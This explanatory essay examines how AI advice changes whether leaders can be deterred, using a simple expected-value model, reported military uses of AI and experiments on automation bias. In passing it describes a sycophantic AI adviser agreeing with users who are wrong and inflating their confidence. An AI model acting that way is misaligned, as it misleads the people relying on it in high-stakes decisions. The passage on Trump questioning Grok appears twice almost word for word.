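# How AI Advice Changes Whether Human Leaders Can Be Deterred

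## When a leader can be deterred, and where AI enters the decision

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the action look likely to fail or to bring them more harm than gain. In most theories of deterrence, which developed around nuclear weapons after 1945, human leaders weigh the threats of other human leaders. People still decide whether to attack, retaliate or back down, but artificial intelligence (AI) now supplies some of the information and advice they use. Intelligence analysts use it to interpret what an enemy is doing, military staffs use it to pick targets, and a US president has reportedly asked a chatbot how a foreign population would react to the capture of its ruler. Such advice might make a leader respond more or less to an opponent's threats. It might also make a leader more cautious or more reckless, which is a separate effect but easy to confuse with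 the first.

### What a threat has to change

Most writers on deterrence start from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who helped build nuclear strategy in the 1950s and 1960s. Schelling argued that a threat works by changing what the other side expects to happen if it acts. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarizes the four conditions he thought this requires. The threatener must communicate the threat clearly, and the threat must endanger something the target values. The target must find the threat credible and must also believe that holding back will spare it, because a leader who expects to be bombed either way gains nothing by complying.

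A little arithmetic captures most of this. Suppose a leader acts if

pB − rC > W

Here p is the leader's estimate of the chance that the action succeeds, and B is the value of success. The threat's credibility, r, is the leader's estimate of the chance that the opponent carries it out, and C is the loss that would result. W is the value the leader expects from waiting, which can be negative if the leader thinks the country's position is getting much worse or an attack is coming.

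An opponent can try to deter a leader by changing any of these quantities. Air defences and hardened bunkers lower p, which strategists call deterrence by denial. The prospect of retaliation raises rC, which they call deterrence by punishment. Reassurance keeps W from falling. All of these quantities are the leader's perceptions, and as Lonergan notes, a threat's effect depends on how the adversary perceives and understands it. An AI system can therefore strengthen or weaken deterrence by changing a leader's estimates, even if military forces stay the same.

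The numbers below are illustrative. They show the mechanism and estimate nothing about any real leader. B is 100 and C is 300 throughout.

| Situation | p | r | W | Value of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any AI advice | 0.5 | 0.3 | −20 | −40 | Refrains |
| AI forecast raises the chance of success | 0.8 | 0.3 | −20 | −10 | Attacks |
| The forecast also raises the chance of retaliation | 0.8 | 0.4 | −20 | −40 | Refrains |
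| AI warns of an enemy strike; p and r as at first | 0.5 | 0.3 | −60 | −40 | Attacks |

At the start, the leader expects 50 − 90 = −40 from acting and −20 from waiting, so the leader holds back. A more optimistic forecast raises the value of acting to −10. The leader then attacks, because the expected loss is smaller than the loss from waiting. A ten-point rise in r would cancel the thirty-point rise in p, because the loss from retaliation is three times the gain from success. An accurate forecast of the battle can therefore push a leader into war if it leaves out the enemy's retaliation.

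In the last row, the value the leader places on acting is unchanged. The leader attacks anyway out of first-strike fear, the belief that the opponent is about to attack, which makes waiting look dangerous.

Rearranging the condition shows that a threat deters the leader only if its credibility, r, is at least (pB − W)/C. Before any advice, this threshold is 0.23, so a threat the leader rates at 0.3 narrowly succeeds. The optimistic forecast raises the threshold to 0.33 and the warning raises it to 0.37, so the same threat fails in either case. A threat rated at 0.9 would still deter the leader in both cases, so advice matters most where deterrence was already marginal.

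Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist to argue that nuclear weapons keep the peace, held that they make leaders cautious because the damage is so easy to foresee. If C in the example is a hundred times larger, to reflect nuclear retaliation, a retaliation risk of about a quarter of one per cent is enough to deter. The AI forecast raises that threshold to a third of one per cent, which hardly matters. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, doubts that Waltz's argument still holds with AI, which in her view adds speed, opacity and bias to decisions he took to be simple. Her argument is conceptual, and she acknowledges how little evidence exists on AI in real nuclear crises. The arithmetic gives her some support, because if a leader comes to believe a nuclear attack is coming regardless, W includes the same enormous number and the fear of retaliation no longer restrains that leader.

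The condition simplifies by treating p and r as separate estimates, when a strike that destroys the enemy's missiles raises one and lowers the other. Erskine and Miller (2026) raise a version of this worry in *Computer says, "war"*: AI-assisted surveillance could make mobile missile launchers and submarines easier to find, which would tempt the side that can find them to strike and frighten the side that owns them. The condition also assumes that leaders reason in expected values, and critics of deterrence theory have pointed out since the 1970s that not all of them do. Its sharp distinction between acting and waiting may reflect a specifically American view. Lonergan cites work by Dima Adamsky showing that Russian strategists treat deterrence as a continuum running through peace and war, whereas American theory holds that deterrence has failed once force starts. The condition is best used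 to clarify claims that AI advice makes war more likely, by requiring whoever makes them to say which term the advice changes.

### Cautious leaders and deterrable ones

A leader is deterrable if the choice to act changes when an opponent's threat becomes more credible or more severe. Many leaders who keep the peace are not deterrable in this sense. With p at 0.5 and B at 100, attacking is worth 50 if the opponent never retaliates, so a leader content with the status quo, for whom waiting is worth 60, stays home whatever the opponent threatens. A leader for whom waiting is worth less than −250 attacks even when retaliation is certain. Threats can change the decision only when waiting is worth between −250 and 50. The leader in the table's first row, for whom waiting is worth −20, is deterred by the threat and would attack without it.

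If players in a wargame (a simulated crisis in which they make the decisions) choose less force when they have an AI adviser, the adviser has made them more cautious, but not necessarily easier to deter. It may have made them more pessimistic about success or more willing to wait. Leaders whose adviser talked them out of every war would not be deterrable, because the opponent's threats would make no difference to their choices. To test whether the adviser also makes players easier to deter, experimenters would have to vary the opponent's threat and check whether players' choices respond to it more with the adviser than without.

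Suppose an opponent moves missiles closer to the border to strengthen deterrence. The threat becomes more credible: r rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and, with p back at 0.5, the value of attacking falls from −40 to −70. But the leader, with or without a machine's help, takes the movement as preparation for a strike, and W, the value of waiting, falls from −20 to −80. The leader, who was holding back, now attacks, because the value of waiting fell by 60 and the value of attacking by only 30. This illustrates Schelling's point about reassurance. AI advice that helps a leader see how credible a threat is supports deterrence. But if the same advice also persuades the leader that the threat will be carried out whatever they do, it can more than cancel that effect.

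### From the battlefield to the war-room

The software at issue is the decision-support system, which analyses information or suggests actions but leaves the decision to a person. Erskine and Miller distinguish it from automated self-defence, in which a government lets a machine respond to an attack by itself, for instance when autonomous underwater vehicles from two navies meet. No leader is making the decision at that moment, so there is no leader to deter.

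Governments have largely ruled out that kind of delegation for nuclear weapons. President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions on nuclear use, and Britain, France and the United States have made similar pledges. Erskine and Miller reply that keeping a human in charge settles less than it seems to, because the human may be relying on data, conclusions and recommendations that AI produced. In the terms used above, the pledges assign the comparison of pB − rC with W to a human but don't cover where the estimates come from.

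Both scholars led workshops for *Anticipating the Future of War*, a project that has done much to bring this question to academic attention. It ran at the Australian National University (ANU) from 2022 to 2025 with funding from Australia's Department of Defence. The project studied how AI might affect the decision to fight at all, whereas earlier scholarship and diplomacy on military AI had concentrated on weapons and targeting. According to its policy report, Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the project brought together some twenty researchers in political science, law, computer science, psychology and other fields, who met in June 2023 and July 2024 and tried out their recommendations on senior Australian officials. The project also led to two special issues of academic journals.

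The project organised its work around four "complications". AI may displace human judgement, and with it the forbearance and fear that deterrence theory assumes. People may defer to machines (automation bias). Opaque systems may leave a state unable to explain why it went to war. And AI may change how governments are organised, including their chains of command.

Two of the project's policy briefs suggest that AI could move W in opposite directions. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes think AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis see that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that their own moves may have caused it. They use thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and on Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow. A leader who reads an opponent's alert as a sign of fear rather than preparation for an attack has less reason to strike first. Benjamin Zala worries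 about AI in early warning, where a mistaken assessment can directly increase the fear of being hit. He recommends that governments limit what they use AI-assisted warning data for, and would prefer that it guide evasive manoeuvres rather than judgements about whether to shoot. Neither brief tests its claim on decision-makers. Much of the project's output likewise relies on concepts, law and scenarios, though Paul Lushenko's experiment on trust in AI among US military officers is an exception. The project identifies ways AI could matter but provides much less evidence about how large the effects are.

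### Targeting staffs, intelligence analysts, heads of government

AI advice can enter a decision at three levels: among the staffs who choose targets, in the assessments that intelligence services write, and in the options put to a head of government. There is less public evidence at each higher level.

Targeting is the best documented use. US officials told reporters that in the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a program that merges data and supports decisions, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn court statement that US forces had also used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to fire "2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" (quoted in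 The New Republic, *Pentagon Used Elon Musk’s Notoriously Bad Grok AI to Bomb Iran*). He was helping the government argue that a court should dismiss a pollution lawsuit against xAI on national security grounds, so he had a strong reason to make Grok sound indispensable.

By the time a staff is working through a list like that, the leader has usually decided to fight, and deterrence has failed. But targeting tools still affect the next decision. A military that can strike 2,000 targets in four days will tell its leader that the chance of success is high, and it may well be right. It will have less to tell the leader about how the enemy will respond. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders that predictions based on physical laws differ from predictions about people, and that no system can remove the uncertainty from a question like "What will the enemy do?" If so,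 AI advice will tend to be more definite about p than about r, and the second row of the table is the worrying one.

Intelligence assessment is closer to the decision. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a CIA analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as leaders delegating both their senses and the interpretation of what those senses pick up. Anything that changes how analysts work therefore changes what a leader perceives, even if the leader never uses an AI system. The agencies are adopting AI quickly. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said in mid-2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free way of adopting new technology, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. Erskine and Miller add that contractors have already tried out systems meant to predict enemy attacks, including one designed to predict attacks by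 the Taliban.

In one incident, an error at this level nearly led to military action. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN investigation published in September 2026, describes a false report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the Iran war. The report said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026), which relays the details of CNN's investigation, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to examine intelligence connected with the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence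 report, which went out through normal channels. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two others said aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the intelligence more closely and called off the operation. One source said the report had come close to starting a war.

The accounts differ on who caught the mistake. Menon credits officials who re-examined the intelligence, while the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. Both versions rest on CNN's anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Even so, the report's effect on the decision is clear enough. If the cargo were nuclear, letting the ship sail on would look dangerous and stopping it would look valuable, so the report lowered W and raised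 B. Nothing about China had changed, but whatever response the planners expected from Beijing now had to outweigh a stronger case for stopping the ship. The ordinary format of an intelligence report also lent authority to a chatbot's output, since later readers had no obvious sign of where it came from.

Menon's account does not say that the president saw the report. In a larger crisis, the president might see several such reports at once. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect them to build their own systems and send up competing AI-assisted assessments. According to The Jerusalem Post, officials told CNN that parts of the government already use different tools under different safety standards. General access to AI is also spreading. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product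 to its approved tools for unclassified work in August 2026.

Little is documented about how top leaders use AI. In January 2026 Erskine and Miller called direct AI contributions to decisions on war "imminent and inevitable", though they conceded that this was still speculative. If later reporting is right, something close to it had happened a month earlier. *Time* magazine, quoted in Goddard's *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026), reported that in December 2025 Donald Trump spent hours in the Oval Office questioning Grok, with Musk present. At the time, Trump was ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said were carrying drugs. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was there, Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. The next month Trump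 ordered the capture and crowds did celebrate. Officials said he came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

The episode is evidence that a head of government has consulted a chatbot before using force, but it is very weak evidence about deterrence. The account of Grok's answer comes from one unnamed official and does not show that the answer changed anything. Trump was already using force against Venezuela and may have made up his mind. As reported, he asked about the public mood, which affects the chance and value of success, and not about whether anyone would retaliate. I think the most important detail is that the forecast came true, because a leader may give more weight to the next one, which could be about a country that can hit back.

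Reliable evidence about how heads of government use AI is scarce. In January 2026 Erskine and Miller called direct AI contributions to decisions on war "imminent and inevitable", though they conceded in the same article that this was still speculative. If later reporting is right, something close to it had happened a month earlier. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *Time* magazine report that Donald Trump spent hours asking Grok questions during an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. At the time, he was ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said were carrying drugs. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was there, Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the next month, and crowds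 did celebrate. Officials said he came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

The account of Grok's answer comes from one unnamed official and does not show that the answer changed anything. Trump was already using force against Venezuelan boats and may have already made up his mind. As reported, he asked about the public mood, which affects the chance and value of success, and not about whether anyone would retaliate. The episode is therefore evidence that a head of government consulted a chatbot before using force, but very weak evidence about deterrence. The fact that the forecast came true may matter more than the consultation itself, because Trump could give more weight to a chatbot's answer next time, when the question might be about a country that can hit back.

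Fuller advice is easy enough to produce. Alex de Waal of Tufts University asked Anthropic's Claude to write a memo from the national security adviser on joining Israel in an attack on Iran, using only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier. The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes the result. The memo, which took about four minutes, put the chance of a rapid Iranian political collapse at 10 to 15 per cent (a low p). It also predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz and strike American and Gulf facilities without waiting to see how the fighting went (a very high r). De Waal checked the dates of the memo's sources, but he wrote his prompt after the war had begun, so hindsight may have shaped the question. He also says he does not know what advice Trump received.

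Others have argued about what a president's AI adviser would do without having one to study. An essay in Lawfare assumes that presidents will eventually have a dedicated model. It suggests that AI would have improved the intelligence in the Cuban missile crisis, when the CIA badly underestimated how many Soviet troops were on the island. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them and make those assumptions seem like objective analysis. A leader who received such advice would keep the same p and r but be more confident in both.

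Better evidence may depend on whether Trump's AI conversations are kept as presidential records. In October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a briefing on how it keeps records of AI use, citing both the Grok conversation and the Chinese ship (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They argue that the president's prompts and the answers he received fall under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property (see also Dille, 2026, *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*). If they are right and the exchanges survive, historians may eventually be able to check whether Trump asked Grok about Maduro before or after he had decided.

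## Whether officers and leaders follow machine advice

Advice can change a leader's estimates only as far as the leader believes it. The leader in the earlier table puts the chance of success at 0.5 and then sees an AI forecast of 0.8. With the threat of retaliation unchanged, attacking becomes the better choice once the leader's estimate passes 0.7. A leader who averages the two numbers gets 0.65 and does not attack. The forecast leads to war only if the leader gives it more than two-thirds of the weight.

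Distrust can also lead to war. Suppose a leader already puts the chance of success at 0.8 and the chance of retaliation at 0.3, and is about to attack. An accurate AI assessment then puts the chance of retaliation at 0.4. Giving the assessment a little over a third of the weight would be enough to deter this leader. A leader who dismisses it attacks, underestimating the chance of retaliation. Whether trust in machines makes leaders easier to deter therefore depends on which estimate the advice changes and whether the advice is right.

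### Over-reliance and aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when someone follows the machine's wrong advice, sometimes despite contrary evidence in plain view. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when one knows it to be better than the alternative. Applying either term requires knowing how accurate the machine is. For example, the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely, so a pilot who complies is not showing automation bias. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn 2025) uses this case as an example of a system that deserves more trust than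 even an elite pilot.

Research on automation bias grew out of aviation. In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The experimenters told both groups that the ordinary instruments were 100% reliable, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Students with the computer missed events that it failed to flag, and they did worse on the monitoring task than students who had only the instruments. Some also followed recommendations that contradicted the instruments and their training.

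The aid was still useful when it worked. *Automation*, a report from the same research programme, shows that on events where the aid made no error, people who had it were 88.67% accurate and people who did not were 83.68% accurate. The users' accuracy was almost the same as the aid's own reliability of 88%, so they seem to have adopted its errors as well as its correct advice.

Omission errors deserve more attention in a crisis than they usually get. When a forecast leaves out the enemy's retaliation, a leader has to notice that it is missing, because the forecast contains no false statement to catch. Most of the later military experiments can't detect these errors because they test only whether people follow a wrong recommendation.

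Two air-defence incidents show why neither trusting nor distrusting a machine is a safe default. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles, identify them, and can fire without human input if their operators allow it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the two services taught their people to treat these similar systems very differently.

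The Army preferred to run the Patriot missile system in automatic mode because it was faster, and critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. Two of them, which killed three people in total, began with the misidentification of coalition aircraft. In some of these incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that left the decision to fire to a person, who approved firing on a misidentified aircraft.

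The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft and warned them in training that the equipment could fail. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had also hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

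Kahn and colleagues write that the Vincennes crew did not seem to recognise the machine's information, a more cautious account than the common one that the crew rejected it. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the case is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, since people who expect an attack can misread a display they trust completely. A leader who is sure that the enemy is about to strike could misread an accurate AI assessment in the same way.

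### How often people follow wrong advice

We can't tell from accidents how often people defer to machines, because investigators study the cases that went wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from a partly hidden image. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether its source had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

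People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People's confidence in their own ability also affected how often they switched. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

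Switching answers is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one is using the machine well. Among people who did badly during practice, about half of the switches were improvements for those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad.

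Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. The paper's statistical model, however, gives rates about twice as high:

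| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which the person followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share if the advice was wrong in half of them | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Model's estimate, from wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The lower figures include trials in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The model excludes those trials, so its figures better measure how often people accept a machine's mistake.

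Even the model's figures probably understate the difference between the two groups, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%. If both groups did as well in the real rounds, wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer in about 200 of the cadets' trials and 410 of the public's. It would then have misled the cadets in roughly 10% of those trials and the public in roughly 35%.

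The practice scores also suggest that the cadets' advantage may have come from being better at the task and so needing less help. With two possible answers, the public's 52% is about what guessing would produce, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice. Kahn and colleagues' model still finds a difference after adjusting for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when people had much less experience of AI.

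The figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. They counted a trial as aversion if the AI was right and the person did not switch to its answer, which gives 229 trials for the cadets. But the AI was right in only about 258 of the cadets' trials, and a cadet whose first answer was also right had nothing to switch. Going by the practice scores, correct advice would have contradicted the cadets only about 60 times, so in most of the 229 trials the cadet and the AI must have agreed from the start. The 718 trials counted as aversion for the public have the same problem.

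People who keep a wrong answer after receiving correct advice may be confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the machine, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate the two. Their finding that cadets are less prone to automation bias is fairly solid, but the apparent 44% rate of aversion should not be used to estimate how often officers reject good advice.

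### Approving strikes in an experiment and in Gaza

Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI military targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel (*Black Box Warfare*, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, and the gap was wider when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that giving participants more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

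The participants were wrong to prefer human intelligence only if the AI system was at least as accurate. The system was supplying grounds for strikes, so distrusting it meant using less force. If it had advised calling a strike off, the same distrust would have favoured going ahead. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that officers would be cautious about AI advice to attack, but little about how they would treat AI advice to hold back.

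By contrast, press accounts of the war in Gaza describe operators approving some machine suggestions within seconds. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader in the comments on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), says that an Israeli system called Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. It adds that operators reportedly approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Responsible Statecraft, citing the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, describes approvals that took a few seconds and calls them rubber-stamping.

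These accounts are disputed. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* states the Israeli military's principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues cite later *Washington Post* reporting and judge that the early stories of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

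Even if the 20-second approvals happened, they could be consistent with the experiment. Reviewing 37,000 targets takes about 200 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. Officers with that workload might approve targets quickly whatever they think of the machine, while participants in an experiment have only a handful of cases and know that researchers will examine their answers. Commanders may also decide as policy that a brief check is enough. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that when procedures instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with senior officers and not with an individual operator's bias.

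Officers' scepticism about each recommendation also does little to limit how many targets they approve in total. To illustrate, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. Officers who rejected half of the AI's suggestions would still approve about 9,000 a year. Longer target lists could therefore raise a leader's estimate of success even if every officer distrusted the software.

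### When people can't check for themselves

People deferred to a machine far more in the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 135 people took part in a simulated drone operation. They saw eight images in a row, each for about two-thirds of a second and each marked as showing enemies or allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it showed enemies or allies. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

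When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and their decision about whether to kill 61.9% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, close to chance. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. They received no feedback on their accuracy, so they could not learn that its advice was worthless.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found almost the opposite in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a study of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. They watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching and chose whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels of the kind that image-recognition software produces, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels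 made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees chose correctly.

Trainees had plenty of room to improve in one series of clips, where they did far worse when the stranger was holding a camera than when he was holding a rifle. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, trainees decided correctly about nine times in ten with the rifle and three times in ten with the camera. Labels that correctly identified the camera did not noticeably help, but with only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

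Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees may have ignored the labels because the briefing warned that they could be wrong. But the robot gave Holbrook's participants a similar warning, and they followed its advice anyway. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people put more trust in what they can see for themselves, which fits both experiments better. The trainees could see the stranger on the screen, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a mark. Holbrook's data on confidence fit this explanation too. Participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had initially been 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it.

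The robot also affected people who did not change their minds. When it agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16%, even though its advice was random. A sycophantic AI adviser, which tends to agree with its user even when the user is wrong, would raise confidence in this way more often than a random one.

Some questions leaders ask are about what to value, so they have no answer that can be checked. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended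 protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again.

The groups were small, so there could be a real difference between robots and humans despite their near-identical rates. Cadets who changed their minds once usually did so again when the advice reversed, and 16 of the 30 ended up back at their original position. For those cadets, the order of the advice could have mattered more than whether it came from a machine.

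### Training and explanation

Training is the remedy militaries are best placed to use, since they can require it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and its cadets accepted fewer wrong recommendations than the public. Cadets also switched their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it had not (4.6%), while the public's two rates were almost the same. But West Point also selects its students, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training caused the difference.

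A short introductory course in AI may be worse than no training, because it could lead complete beginners to rely on the machine more. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background in AI switched their answers most often. The Army's drills with Patriot showed that the content of training also matters. Kahn argues more broadly that requiring a human in the loop creates a false sense of security unless the organisation also tests its systems properly and trains the people who use them.

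Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. As AI systems improve, people will have fewer chances to see them fail, and will probably be less ready when they do.

Explaining a machine's recommendations appears to reduce aversion to them. In the Israeli experiments, more detail about the basis for a recommendation raised approval of AI-supported strikes to the same level as approval of strikes supported by human intelligence. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* describes this as more thoughtful evaluation. It may be, but a higher approval rate doesn't establish it. A good explanation should lead people to accept more of a machine's right recommendations and fewer of its wrong ones, but approval would also rise if the explanation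 merely persuaded them to accept more of both.

Kahn and colleagues cite work showing that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that best reduce automation bias push users to check the output independently. Users can do this when identifying an aircraft from a picture, but it is much harder when judging whether a foreign government will retaliate.

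Evidence is mixed on whether holding people responsible for results makes them check machine advice more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered instrument readings that would have supported the automation but never appeared. If officials misremember in the same way, an inquiry that relies on their memories will overstate how carefully they checked a machine's advice.

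### From officers to heads of government

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The military draws its generals and admirals from the ranks of these officers, who were probably the most senior people in any of these experiments. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology in a war against a major power and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology to estimate how much each one affected their trust.

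On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. The risk of civilian deaths lowered trust the most, to 0.47 for systems where that risk was highest. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, which is some evidence against the idea that officers will trust AI because their rivals use it.

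These officers were discriminating in their trust, but the survey is weaker evidence about decisions on war than its title suggests. Lushenko presents it as a study of strategic decision-making, yet the officers rated technologies used on the battlefield, for tasks such as strikes and intelligence collection. They also knew how many civilians would die, which nobody knows in advance, and they reported how much they trusted a system without having to act on its advice. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey can't reproduce the stress and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Simulations such as those run by the political scientist Christopher Whyte come closer to crisis conditions, but they are mainly evidence about how AI affects how long leaders deliberate.

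A head of government usually receives a machine's advice through other people, which in principle offers some protection. If two reviewers each accepted wrong advice 8.3% of the time, as the cadets did, and judged it independently, both would accept it less than 1% of the time. But staff reviews are rarely independent, and later reviewers may not know that a machine was involved, as happened with the false report about the Chinese ship. If the leader doesn't know either, an aversion to machine advice offers no protection, and by then trusted officials have also endorsed the advice.

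Leaders are also closer to Holbrook's participants than to the Australian trainees, because they can't check a screen to see whether an enemy will retaliate. They do often have strong opinions. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who were confident in their own ability switched their answers less often, and many people who reach high office are confident in theirs. A leader with firm views about an opponent may therefore resist an AI assessment that a less certain leader would accept. Because confident leaders can be wrong, they could reject a good warning as easily as a bad one.

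The experiments may also understate how much leaders would defer to machine advice. In the aircraft, drone and moral-choice experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, so they had a position to defend. A leader reading a morning briefing often has not yet estimated the chance of retaliation, and the first estimate they see may be the machine's.

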